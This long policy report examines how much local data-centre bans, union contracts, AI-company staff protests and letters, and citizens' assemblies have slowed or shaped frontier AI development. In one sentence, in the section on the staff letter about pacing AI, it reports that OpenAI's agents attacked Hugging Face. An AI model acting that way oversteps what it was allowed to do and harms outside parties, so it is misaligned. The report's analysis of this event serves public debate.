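The most widely quoted estimate appeared in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The three delayed projects total 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due online in 2027. The figures come from a post on X by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres. The firm attributes about 1.5 gigawatts, or 4% of the 2027 total, to local bans and 0.8 gigawatts to a statewide pause in New York.

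SemiAnalysis compared each restriction with records of thousands of projects, with help from AI agents. Local moratoriums covered about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity, but most of it was safe from delay. A moratorium does not normally cancel permits that a company already has, and it may expire before a later project needs one. The project may also be waiting for something else, such as a grid connection. If a data centre takes 18 months to build but cannot connect to the grid for 30, the company has a year to spare, and a six-month moratorium would not delay the opening.

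Forty-five moratoriums in Michigan affected almost no planned data centre capacity. But in Pennsylvania, a township paused applications before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the permission it needed. The pause pushed local approval into the following year, though NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

Other estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Delayed or blocked | Main reason |
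|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | 38 GW due in the US in 2027 | 2.3 GW | Local bans and New York's pause |
| Rystad Energy | 121 GW forecast for the US in 2027–2030 | About 1 GW, or about 3 GW with a long new pause in Texas | State and local pauses |
| Sightline Climate | At least 16 GW planned in the US for 2026 | 30–50% | Shortages of power and electrical equipment |
| Data Center Watch | US projects that met opposition in March–June 2025 | $98 billion | Local opposition |

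In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the energy research company Rystad estimates that slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity forecast for 2027–28 past its planned year, far more than the pauses will. Sightline's figures, reported by Sims in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, look much worse for the industry. SemiAnalysis disputes them, and said in June that its own forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5% in six months. Neither Sightline nor SemiAnalysis attributes most delays to local bans.

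Data Center Watch's total is larger partly because it includes the full value of projects that were only delayed. One was a $17 billion project near Atlanta that a county put on hold with a 180-day moratorium, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Eight projects were blocked outright that quarter, but the companies may have built similar ones elsewhere.

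SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too low, because it predates the November votes and omits Texas's permit pause. It also cannot include projects that companies never proposed because they expected a fight. This deterrent effect could grow, though Archie Hall of The Economist guessed after visiting Michigan and Ohio that it would change where companies build more than whether they build.

### Maine and Texas

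In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. It would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The bill would have had almost no effect on the pace of AI development. *AI數據中心泡沫破裂？*, a Chinese-language report by 莊, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it affected less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity. At least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions by November.

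Companies plan to build far more data-centre capacity in Texas, 88 gigawatts according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. In August the state's grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals for large new data-centre connections. Governor Greg Abbott then told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, and it stopped in September. It resumed reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his election. ERCOT's pause was still in place in early December. An audit was due by 10 December, and the state utility regulator was to meet on the 17th.

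The timing suggests that Abbott wanted to reassure voters, though the regulator might have resumed its reviews anyway. The timing also shows that a pause is weak if a governor can lift it alone. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for Texans.

Rystad estimates that a new pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity, or half that if enough developers file for permits before it starts. If the pauses lasted another year, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. The difference is just under three months of construction at the average rate Rystad forecasts. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

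### Moving elsewhere and paying more

AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* reports that a developer turned to a neighbouring district after its proposed data centre met opposition in Memphis. In Digi24's Romanian report *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, Harwood's mayor said that the town's data centre would almost certainly have gone to nearby Fargo if the town had not acted quickly. Harwood would then still have had a data centre nearby, but only Fargo would have collected the taxes.

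Companies were already moving for other reasons. Andrew Batson of the property firm JLL told the Los Angeles Times that neighbouring states served almost all of the data-centre demand coming from California, where industrial electricity costs more than twice the national average. Companies that move can still face opposition. The Week's *Data centers* reported that Google had to stop work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. After the midterms, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

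The National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will charge higher rents because limits on new ones protect them from competition. A frontier developer with plenty of money could outbid smaller companies for this space and keep training on schedule. Local bans might then protect the leading developers from new rivals instead of slowing them down.

The clearest case of a serious delay to a frontier developer's supply of computing power is Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis reported that it had slipped from 2026 to 2029 because of problems with a gas pipeline and emissions permits. State regulators, rather than local voters, blocked the pipeline. OpenAI can use other data centres, so the delay does not establish that it trained any model later than it otherwise would have.

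Opposition has done more to change the terms on which companies build. Google said it would stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Amazon promised to disclose more about its water use, according to Truthout. Rystad expects the most lasting change to be the cost of reserving power. From January, for example, Virginia will require new data centres to commit to 14-year contracts and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A one-gigawatt campus could have to put up $1.5 billion. That would discourage speculative projects much more than a frontier developer that was sure it would use the power.

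## Case reports: strikes, union contracts and the staff of AI companies

Few citizens live near a proposed data centre, but most adults could withhold their work. Since 2023, American unions have won contract terms on AI from film studios, hospitals and a city government. These terms limit how employers use AI but do not affect how fast companies develop it. The staff of frontier developers could slow development directly because they improve the models. So far they have mostly used this power to oppose military contracts, and once to bring back a dismissed chief executive.

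### What workers have won from employers that use AI

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, set the early model. In 2023, the studios rejected its proposed limits on AI and offered annual meetings about technology instead. About 11,500 writers then went on strike for 148 days, and actors began their own strike in July. Studios could not make most new shows without scripts, and AI was a poor substitute for the writers.

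Under the contract that ended the strike, AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", according to the union's summary. A studio therefore cannot pay a writer less by treating her script as a rewrite of an AI draft. She may choose to use AI with the studio's consent, but it cannot require her to. The studio must also tell her if any material it gives her came from AI.

The 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. In April 2026, writers approved a new four-year contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026), this time without a strike. The new contract keeps the earlier AI terms. Studios must also inform the union and negotiate if they use writers' material to train commercial generative AI, but they did not commit to paying for it, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). Screen Daily described the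 new duty as applying when studios want to license scripts to AI systems.

Unions, like voters, have to choose between the things they want. John August, who helped lead the writers' negotiations, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026) that healthcare was a top priority at the start. The studios agreed to put more than $320 million into the health fund. Writers might have won payment for AI training if they had been willing to accept less on healthcare, or to strike again in an industry that was already shrinking.

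Actors also reached a deal without striking in 2026. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported that it included protections against AI-generated performers. More than 90% of voters approved it, though only about 19% of eligible members voted. The 2023 strike probably made the threat of another more credible, but we can't tell from peaceful negotiations how much of the deal the studios would have offered without that threat.

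Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months, from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. They won a contract that lets them suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company cannot generate new material from digital copies of their voices or movements. Without this clause, an employer could use the copies to carry on without the performers, and a strike would put much less pressure on it.

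Outside entertainment, about 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026, some for up to 41 days, and won their first contract safeguards on AI. They were also striking over staffing and health benefits, among other issues, so the length of the strike does not measure how much they would have given up for the AI terms alone. In Oakland, California, 94.1% of the city workers who cast ballots voted to authorise a strike. Their later agreement provides for retraining or redeployment instead of layoffs.

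| Workers | Pressure | What they won on AI | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, 2023 | 148-day strike | AI cannot count as a writer; no compulsory use | Use at work |
| Video-game performers, 2025 | Strike of almost 11 months | Consent to digital copies, which performers can suspend during a strike | Use at work |
| Film and television writers, 2026 | Negotiation, without a strike | Notice and negotiation over training on scripts | Use of data |
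| Film and television actors, 2026 | Negotiation, without a strike | Protections against synthetic performers | Use at work |
| New York nurses, 2026 | Strike of up to 41 days | First AI safeguards | Use at work |
| Oakland city workers, 2026 | Strike authorisation | Retraining or redeployment instead of layoffs | Job security |

AI has also come up in labour disputes at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, the news organisation ProPublica and Yale University. These disputes are evidence that workers well beyond Hollywood are making demands about AI, though winning such demands is much harder than making them.

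A hospital can agree not to let AI overrule its nurses, but it can't commit a developer to testing its next model more thoroughly. The writers' new clause on training comes closest to affecting model development, because it could give writers some influence over what a studio sells to a developer. However, the developer could train on other text if it couldn't get the studio's scripts, and the clause does not limit how much computing the developer uses.

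Union contracts could slow development indirectly if they greatly reduced what employers spent on AI. If unionised workplaces provided 10% of a developer's revenue, and new contract terms cut their use of its models by a fifth, the developer would lose 2% of its revenue, which is unlikely to change its research plans. Contracts could also increase AI use, because workers who trust the rules may be more willing to use it.

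### Workers who supply chips, power and buildings

A strike that stopped the production of advanced chips could delay training at several developers at once. In July 2024, thousands of workers at Samsung Electronics, a major maker of memory chips, began the company's first large strike, over pay and leave. Samsung said the strike had not disrupted production, and the union sent its members back to work within about a month. This is weak evidence about what a longer strike could do, since most of the workforce did not take part. Modern chip plants are also highly automated, so they can keep running for some time with fewer people.

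Construction and electrical workers could also delay a data centre, but they have less reason to. Many American building trades unions support data centres because the projects provide well-paid work for their members. If these workers did strike, they would probably settle for better wages and then finish the building. A strike can therefore interrupt the supply of computing without giving the public any say over how developers use it.

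### Google's staff and military work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This is the clearest case of an AI company's staff making it give up a particular use of its technology.

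Google's staff changed what their own company did, but they did not stop the Pentagon's Maven project. Lovely noted in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the data company Palantir took it over, and that Maven later became a route by which the Pentagon used Anthropic's models for classified work. A slowdown at a single developer would likewise change only that developer's work if its rivals carried on.

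Later protests at Google mostly failed. In 2024 the company fired employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reported that 28 were fired, while Lovely gave 50. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Fortune, more than 600 employees signed a letter in 2026 against letting the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work, but Google went ahead with the deal.

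In 2018, Maven was a small contract for Google, and the company lost little by refusing it. By 2026, most of Google's main competitors had agreed to similar terms with the Pentagon, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. Google had also shown that it would dismiss protesters. The 600 people who signed the later letter therefore had less leverage than the thousands who signed in 2018, when they believed that the company would rather keep them.

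Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. According to Lovely, DeepMind's founders had turned down an offer from Facebook worth twice as much, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to such a board and promised that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away two years later, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

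This is the commitment problem again, since Google no longer needed the founders' consent once it owned the company. A better agreement might have let outsiders enforce the promises or given the founders a right to buy the company back.

### How OpenAI's staff restored Altman

OpenAI's employees made a much stronger threat in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so leaving was almost as good for them as staying, but it would have left OpenAI with hardly anyone to build its models. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

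The staff showed they could overrule the people with formal authority over a frontier developer, but they didn't use that power to obtain safety tests or a slower schedule. Some probably admired Altman, and others distrusted a board that had barely explained its decision. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

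Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the employees' letter. The dispute was not about a particular danger, but its outcome would worry a director who wanted to stop a risky release. Staff might threaten to leave again if stopping the release put the value of their shares at risk.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, staff at DeepMind's London offices asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Of the CWU members who voted, 98% had backed the request. Many headlines reported that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, but nobody had yet balloted the whole workforce, and people who have already joined a union are more likely to want it recognised.

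The organisers' demands, as Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* listed them, were:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of Google's promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Organisers also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work that was likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Such a strike would directly slow development. The developer could keep selling its existing models, so it would lose little revenue at first, but it would fall further behind its rivals each week. The organisers wanted to use the threat to change who could use the models, and did not demand slower training.

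Management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. In AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, a Google DeepMind spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which are almost the only subjects on which British law guarantees a recognised union bargaining rights. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) noted that the law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, though a union could still embarrass the company or make it reconsider investing in Britain.

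Of the four demands, the right to refuse a project fits most easily within these limits because it concerns an employee's duties. It could also have a large effect if employees with rare skills used it. If only 20 engineers knew how to adapt a model for a particular military system, and 15 refused, Google would have to delay the work or train replacements. The company could reduce this risk by moving such projects to staff in another country.

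By December the unions were preparing for a formal ballot covering about 1,200 employees. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a report sympathetic to the union, that organisers hoped for a turnout above 50% and needed more votes for recognition than against it. If 601 employees voted, the union could win with 301 votes, about a quarter of the staff. It would then negotiate for everyone, but a strike threat would not be very credible if only a quarter of the workforce supported it.

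Another British ballot shows that a whole workforce can vote differently from its union members. In November, staff at the video-game company Rockstar rejected union recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Recognition would have given them a right to be consulted on the introduction of AI. Rockstar is a different kind of company and had fired 31 union members a year earlier, so its result doesn't predict how DeepMind's staff would vote, but it is a reason not to treat the 98% at DeepMind as a forecast.

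Staff have already won a concession without union recognition. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had helped organise the union, resigned in October over the company's military work and revealed that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that Google then told staff it would not enforce the clause against former employees and removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts. Employees also wanted it removed from existing contracts, and Steinhorn reported in December that the company was considering this.

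This change is modest, but it could matter more for safety than a pay rise, because the public can hardly object to a danger inside a laboratory if the people who know about it cannot speak. Google also lost little from the change, whereas the military contracts it kept bring in revenue and goodwill from governments.

Liguori concluded that petitions had been too weak. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her resignation drew attention that her work inside the company had not, but it left the union with one fewer organiser.

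Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that the British union Prospect has agreed terms with Google that let it speak to the company's UK employees about joining. This makes recruitment easier but gives the union no right to negotiate. Prospect will also have to recruit in an industry where few workers belong to unions. Steinhorn cites US government figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are union members, compared with about 10% in other industries.

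### The letter about pacing AI

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was the staff letter that most directly addressed the pace of AI development. It was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that automated AI research might make capabilities advance too quickly for people to understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

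The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Gold overstated their request in both the headline and the opening of *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The more limited request probably helped the letter attract signatures. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

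The list grew quickly from the 1,134 names that Stan (2026) counted on the first day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A copy of the letter from 29 July had 1,171 names, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written the day after publication, gave 1,224. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported 1,293 shortly before 1 August, and the total later passed 1,300.

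Mowshowitz quoted a rough estimate of how many people at each company had signed by the first evening. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

*Pacing the Frontier* carried less weight than the 2023 letter at OpenAI because it made no threats, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a threat to leave. However, many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* held senior positions, so they may have had more influence than their numbers suggest. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

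The signatories' seniority also makes the letter a poor test of pressure from below. Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating it before publication, but executives who already worried about automated research may have welcomed it. Amodei signed it himself, so it can hardly have been needed to persuade him. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, so it was not purely a staff initiative.

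Anthropic endorsed the letter on the day it appeared. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely, while Meta declined to comment to Gold. Endorsing the letter required little of a company, since the request was addressed to the government and committed no company to a delay.

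The letter may still have made it easier for executives to support coordination in public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because he wanted people to know that others saw a possible need for coordination. Knowing this can matter in a race where each company would stop only if it expected the rest to stop too. A researcher who privately favours restraint may assume that she is unusual until hundreds of her peers at rival companies sign the same statement.

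The federal government did not adopt the signatories' proposal. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and September's White House accord covered each company's own controls and auditing. Members of Congress were more receptive, as the bills on pausing development and auditing automated research suggest. But the attack on Hugging Face gave them a separate reason to act, so the letter's influence is hard to measure.

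### Whether AI will take the researchers' leverage too

Lovely argues that AI workers' power is near its peak because they are building systems to replace themselves. A leading researcher can now command enormous pay because a company cannot easily train a better model without people like her. Once AI can do her work, she will lose that leverage, and Lovely thinks other workers will lose theirs later. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before the company could claim that automation had made them replaceable.

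The argument is sound if AI takes over all of the research, but partial automation could have the opposite effect for a while. Suppose a new model requires ten kinds of work, each done by 100 people, and the company cannot finish it if any one kind stops. If AI takes over nine of them, the remaining 100 people can still stop the whole project. If a delay would cost the company $1 billion, it would be worth paying each of the original 1,000 people up to $1 million to prevent it, but up to $10 million each once only 100 people could cause it.

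A small group can organise a strike more easily than a large one, but the company can also buy its members off more easily. The group's power would disappear suddenly when AI could do the last kind of work that still needed them, and perhaps earlier, if managers believed AI was about to reach that point. Nobody can tell from today's salaries how near that moment is, because pay could keep rising until just before it.

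According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has not had layoffs for years, and its managers worry about losing staff. This suggests that researchers are still hard to replace. No frontier developer has yet faced a strike, so there is too little evidence for Liguori's claim that developers "cannot afford strikes".

Google's history also counts against the idea of a single peak. Its staff had more success against military work in 2018 than between 2024 and 2026, although AI researchers' pay rose sharply in the meantime. Automation cannot explain much of this decline, which began when AI could do little of their work. Staff seem to have lost ground because Google had more to lose by giving in. Staff can therefore be as scarce as ever and still fail if their employer would lose more by agreeing to their demand than from any action they can credibly threaten.

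The case for bargaining early applies to researchers too, whether or not Lovely has the timing right. While they are scarce, they could obtain a lasting right to speak publicly about dangers, or a safety committee that managers cannot dissolve.

### Whether AI staff represent the public

Employees who own shares in an AI company have a reason to favour speed that most citizens do not have. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of her employer's shares, and a rule that delays training would reduce their value by 5%, or $200,000. Suppose she believes the delay would also reduce her risk of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point. US regulators typically value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would make that reduction worth $130,000. On purely selfish grounds she should oppose the rule, but she would support it if she owned no shares.

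Many researchers evidently care about more than this. Liguori gave up her job, and other employees risked theirs by protesting. Shares can also make employees financially secure enough to speak out or leave, though companies can use shares to keep them quiet. In 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI abandoned exit agreements that could have cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company.

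Employees are an unusual group even apart from their wealth. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to apply for a job building it, and those who come to think so may resign, so the staff who remain will tend to be less worried than those who left. But employees may also know about dangers the public has not heard of, so a difference between their views and the public's could reflect better information as well as self-interest.

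The priorities of AI companies' staff can differ from the public's. DeepMind's organisers have concentrated on military use, and one of them told Steinhorn that American AI workers seemed more concerned about risks to humanity's survival. The signatories of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools that might allow a slowdown later, while most Americans in the AI Policy Institute's poll favoured mandatory safety standards.

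Citizens cannot vote in a staff ballot or remove a union representative who ignores them. But they can support laws that protect employees who speak out, such as California's law covering staff who warn of catastrophic dangers, and use what those employees reveal. The independent ethics body that union organisers at DeepMind want could give outsiders a more regular role, but only if its members can see unreleased models and Google cannot dismiss them for objecting.

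## Trials of collective institutions: citizens' assemblies, data bargaining and boycotts

Citizens' assemblies, data bargaining and boycotts let a large, scattered public act as one party. How much they achieve depends partly on whom they represent, but mostly on what a decision-maker loses by ignoring them. So far the public has obtained more from AI companies through courts and state attorneys general than through assemblies, which usually have nothing to withhold.

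### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who study a public question and recommend what the government should do. Organisers usually invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends the members question experts who disagree with each other, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

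Members of a citizens' assembly do not have to please donors or win re-election. However, anyone can decline the invitation, so the members may be unusually interested in AI even if they match the population in age and education.

People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, an advocacy network's summary of 66 studies, reports that assembly members reliably learn about the subject and that people with extreme views can find common ground. Such learning would be useful for AI, since few voters have time to learn how developers test a model. But Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) reviewed evidence from nearly 200 such bodies in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* and concluded that most had little effect on policy because politicians picked the recommendations they liked.

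### Ireland's referendums and France's climate convention

Ireland is the main exception. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. A later assembly of citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, which voters approved in 2018. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2021) counts three successful referendums in all.

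Other Irish recommendations achieved little. Verfassungsblog (2023) described the results as having either a strong political impact or almost none. According to *What happens after a citizens' assembly* (Farrell, 2018), the government agreed to lower the voting age and promised a referendum for 2015, but had not held one by July 2018. Farrell, who led research on both bodies, thought the government had cherry-picked to some extent but had also acted on important proposals.

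Voters do not always follow an assembly. In March 2024, 67% of Irish voters rejected a new constitutional definition of the family and 74% rejected an amendment on care, although a citizens' assembly had considered both subjects (DemocracyNext's *What just happened in Ireland*). The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the care vote did not directly test its advice.

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so the government needed voters' consent to change the law on marriage and abortion anyway. The assemblies gave nervous politicians a reason to ask for it. An American assembly on AI would have less force, because the United States has no national referendum. But about half the states let citizens put proposals on the ballot, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

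France tried a larger assembly without a referendum. After the Gilets Jaunes ("yellow vests") protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron set up a climate convention in 2019. Its 150 members spent nine months working out how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They made 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to send "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. Grist reported that he would find this promise difficult to keep. He later rejected three proposals and committed to the other 146, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*.

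The convention's recommendations were not binding, although One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which argues for democratic control of AI, says they were. Counts of how many the government carried out differ.

| Who counted | Carried out in full | Changed, partial or in progress | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | 75 | 71 | 3 |
| Carbone 4, a consultancy | 18 | 105 | 26 |
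| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government's figures come from Modern Ghana's *Citizens’ panel slams French government response* and predate parliament's debate on the main climate bill. Carbone 4 counted a proposal as carried out only if the government adopted it as written. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), the most recent count, concluded that the convention had more impact than people generally assume. Some of the convention's proposals were new to the established political debate.

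They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. This is discouraging for an assembly that wants slower training or compulsory safety tests, because both are forms of regulation.

The French government could ignore proposals with little political risk. Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, found that it failed to win much support from the wider public. Its members also declined to have their proposals put to a referendum, the step that had made Ireland's assemblies powerful.

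### Assemblies and company forums on AI

Several assemblies have discussed AI. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare in late 2024 and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The Belgian government held a panel over three weekends during its presidency of the European Union in 2024 (Missions Publiques), but EU negotiators had agreed the terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

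A citizens' assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them alongside a survey of 734 residents. People were using AI heavily despite serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

A local assembly in Washington state brought together 40 residents of Snohomish County over three weekends to discuss how their county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The assembly had the advantage of advising a government that can carry out such recommendations itself, though the county cannot tell a frontier developer how to train a model.

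Ireland may go further, as a parliamentary committee recommended in June 2026 that a citizens' assembly consider how the country should deal with AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Even if the government agrees, the European Commission, rather than Ireland, would still enforce the EU's rules on frontier models.

Companies have held forums of their own. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey people before and after they discuss an issue to measure how informed discussion changes opinion. Meta took part in a poll on generative AI with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL. In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash for another poll, on AI agents, with 503 people in the United States and India.

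*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings without committing the company to act on them. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value, so anyone who thought companies should develop agents more slowly had little opportunity to argue for it.

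### Public input to models

Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. The company shapes Claude's behaviour partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 people what principles an AI assistant should follow. Participants could vote on one another's suggestions and add their own.

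Anthropic then tested the principles that had won broad support, and TIME reported that they made Claude slightly less biased without harming its performance. The company also added one principle from the exercise to the version of Claude that customers use: responses should be considerate of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

This is a real change to a frontier model, but Anthropic gave up little to make it. A harder test would be a public request that Anthropic could meet only by making Claude less profitable or delaying its release. Anthropic could have ignored the participants without losing anything, and they were not deciding whether or when it should train a more capable model.

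OpenAI's "democratic inputs" programme, also from 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public on how AI should behave. The grants funded experiments, so they are not evidence that public input affected any released model. One Project, which favours such experiments, acknowledges that they never became binding.

Public input may also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. In *Democratizing AI*, Divya Siddarth, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told Malpani Naismith about a separate project with OpenAI on what ordinary people feared from AI. She said the most common concern was that society would rely on AI too much before understanding it, rather than "fear of doom".

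Two efforts deal more directly with the safety of new models. Siddarth and her co-founder, Saffron Huang, set up a programme at Britain's AI Safety Institute to collect public comments on which dangers the institute should test for in new releases. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* claims that the organisation's evaluations influenced developers' safety decisions and release planning in 2025. This is the organisation's own account, and a developer can change its plans for a release without delaying it.

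### Legitimacy without power

A company can consult the public, accept the cheapest suggestions and then say the public shaped its product. Rose, who works at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that channelling public concern into AI development would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". If he is right, consultation could speed up deployment without making development safer. An assembly with real power faces a different objection, which Giraudet and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Cristina Lafont, that it is a "shortcut" that bypasses everyone who was not chosen.

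The best reply is that advice can gain power from another institution. Ireland's assembly on abortion depended on voters to change the law. An assembly can also help with Olson's problem of organising a large group. A hundred people can study licensing, audits and computing limits so that every voter doesn't have to, and give campaigners one detailed demand to support. Officials who reject the demand then have to explain why a cross-section of their voters was wrong.

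This reply works only if the assembly's proposals can lead to a decision. Giraudet and colleagues recommend telling members beforehand how the government will follow up their proposals. A legislature could, for example, promise to vote on each one by a fixed date. The original objection still applies to a company forum with no such promise.

Another solution is to penalize developers that ignore an assembly's decision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans chosen by lot. After three months of briefing, they would select three constitutions for AI models from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore the choice, but they would give up federal contracts that required one of the three. The council's power would therefore depend on how much those contracts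 were worth. Although it would decide how models should behave, it would have no say over how soon developers trained new ones.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose an assembly to address the pace of AI development that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and national governments. They think that developers, like the American and Chinese governments, would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Building that trust takes verification and a witness that everyone finds credible. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, would not have that credibility.

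Suppose a company gains 10 units if everyone slows down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races, whatever the others do. It should slow down if it thinks the others are more than 60% likely to do the same. If an assembly raised the company's estimate of that likelihood from 50% to 70%, the company would switch from racing to slowing down without anyone forcing it.

But if a company gets 12 units instead of 6 by racing while the others slow down, racing is better for it whatever it expects its rivals to do. An assembly could then slow the company down only with the help of someone who could punish it for racing. The proposal therefore depends on decision-makers wanting a joint slowdown more than they want to win, and on both Washington and Beijing trusting the assembly.

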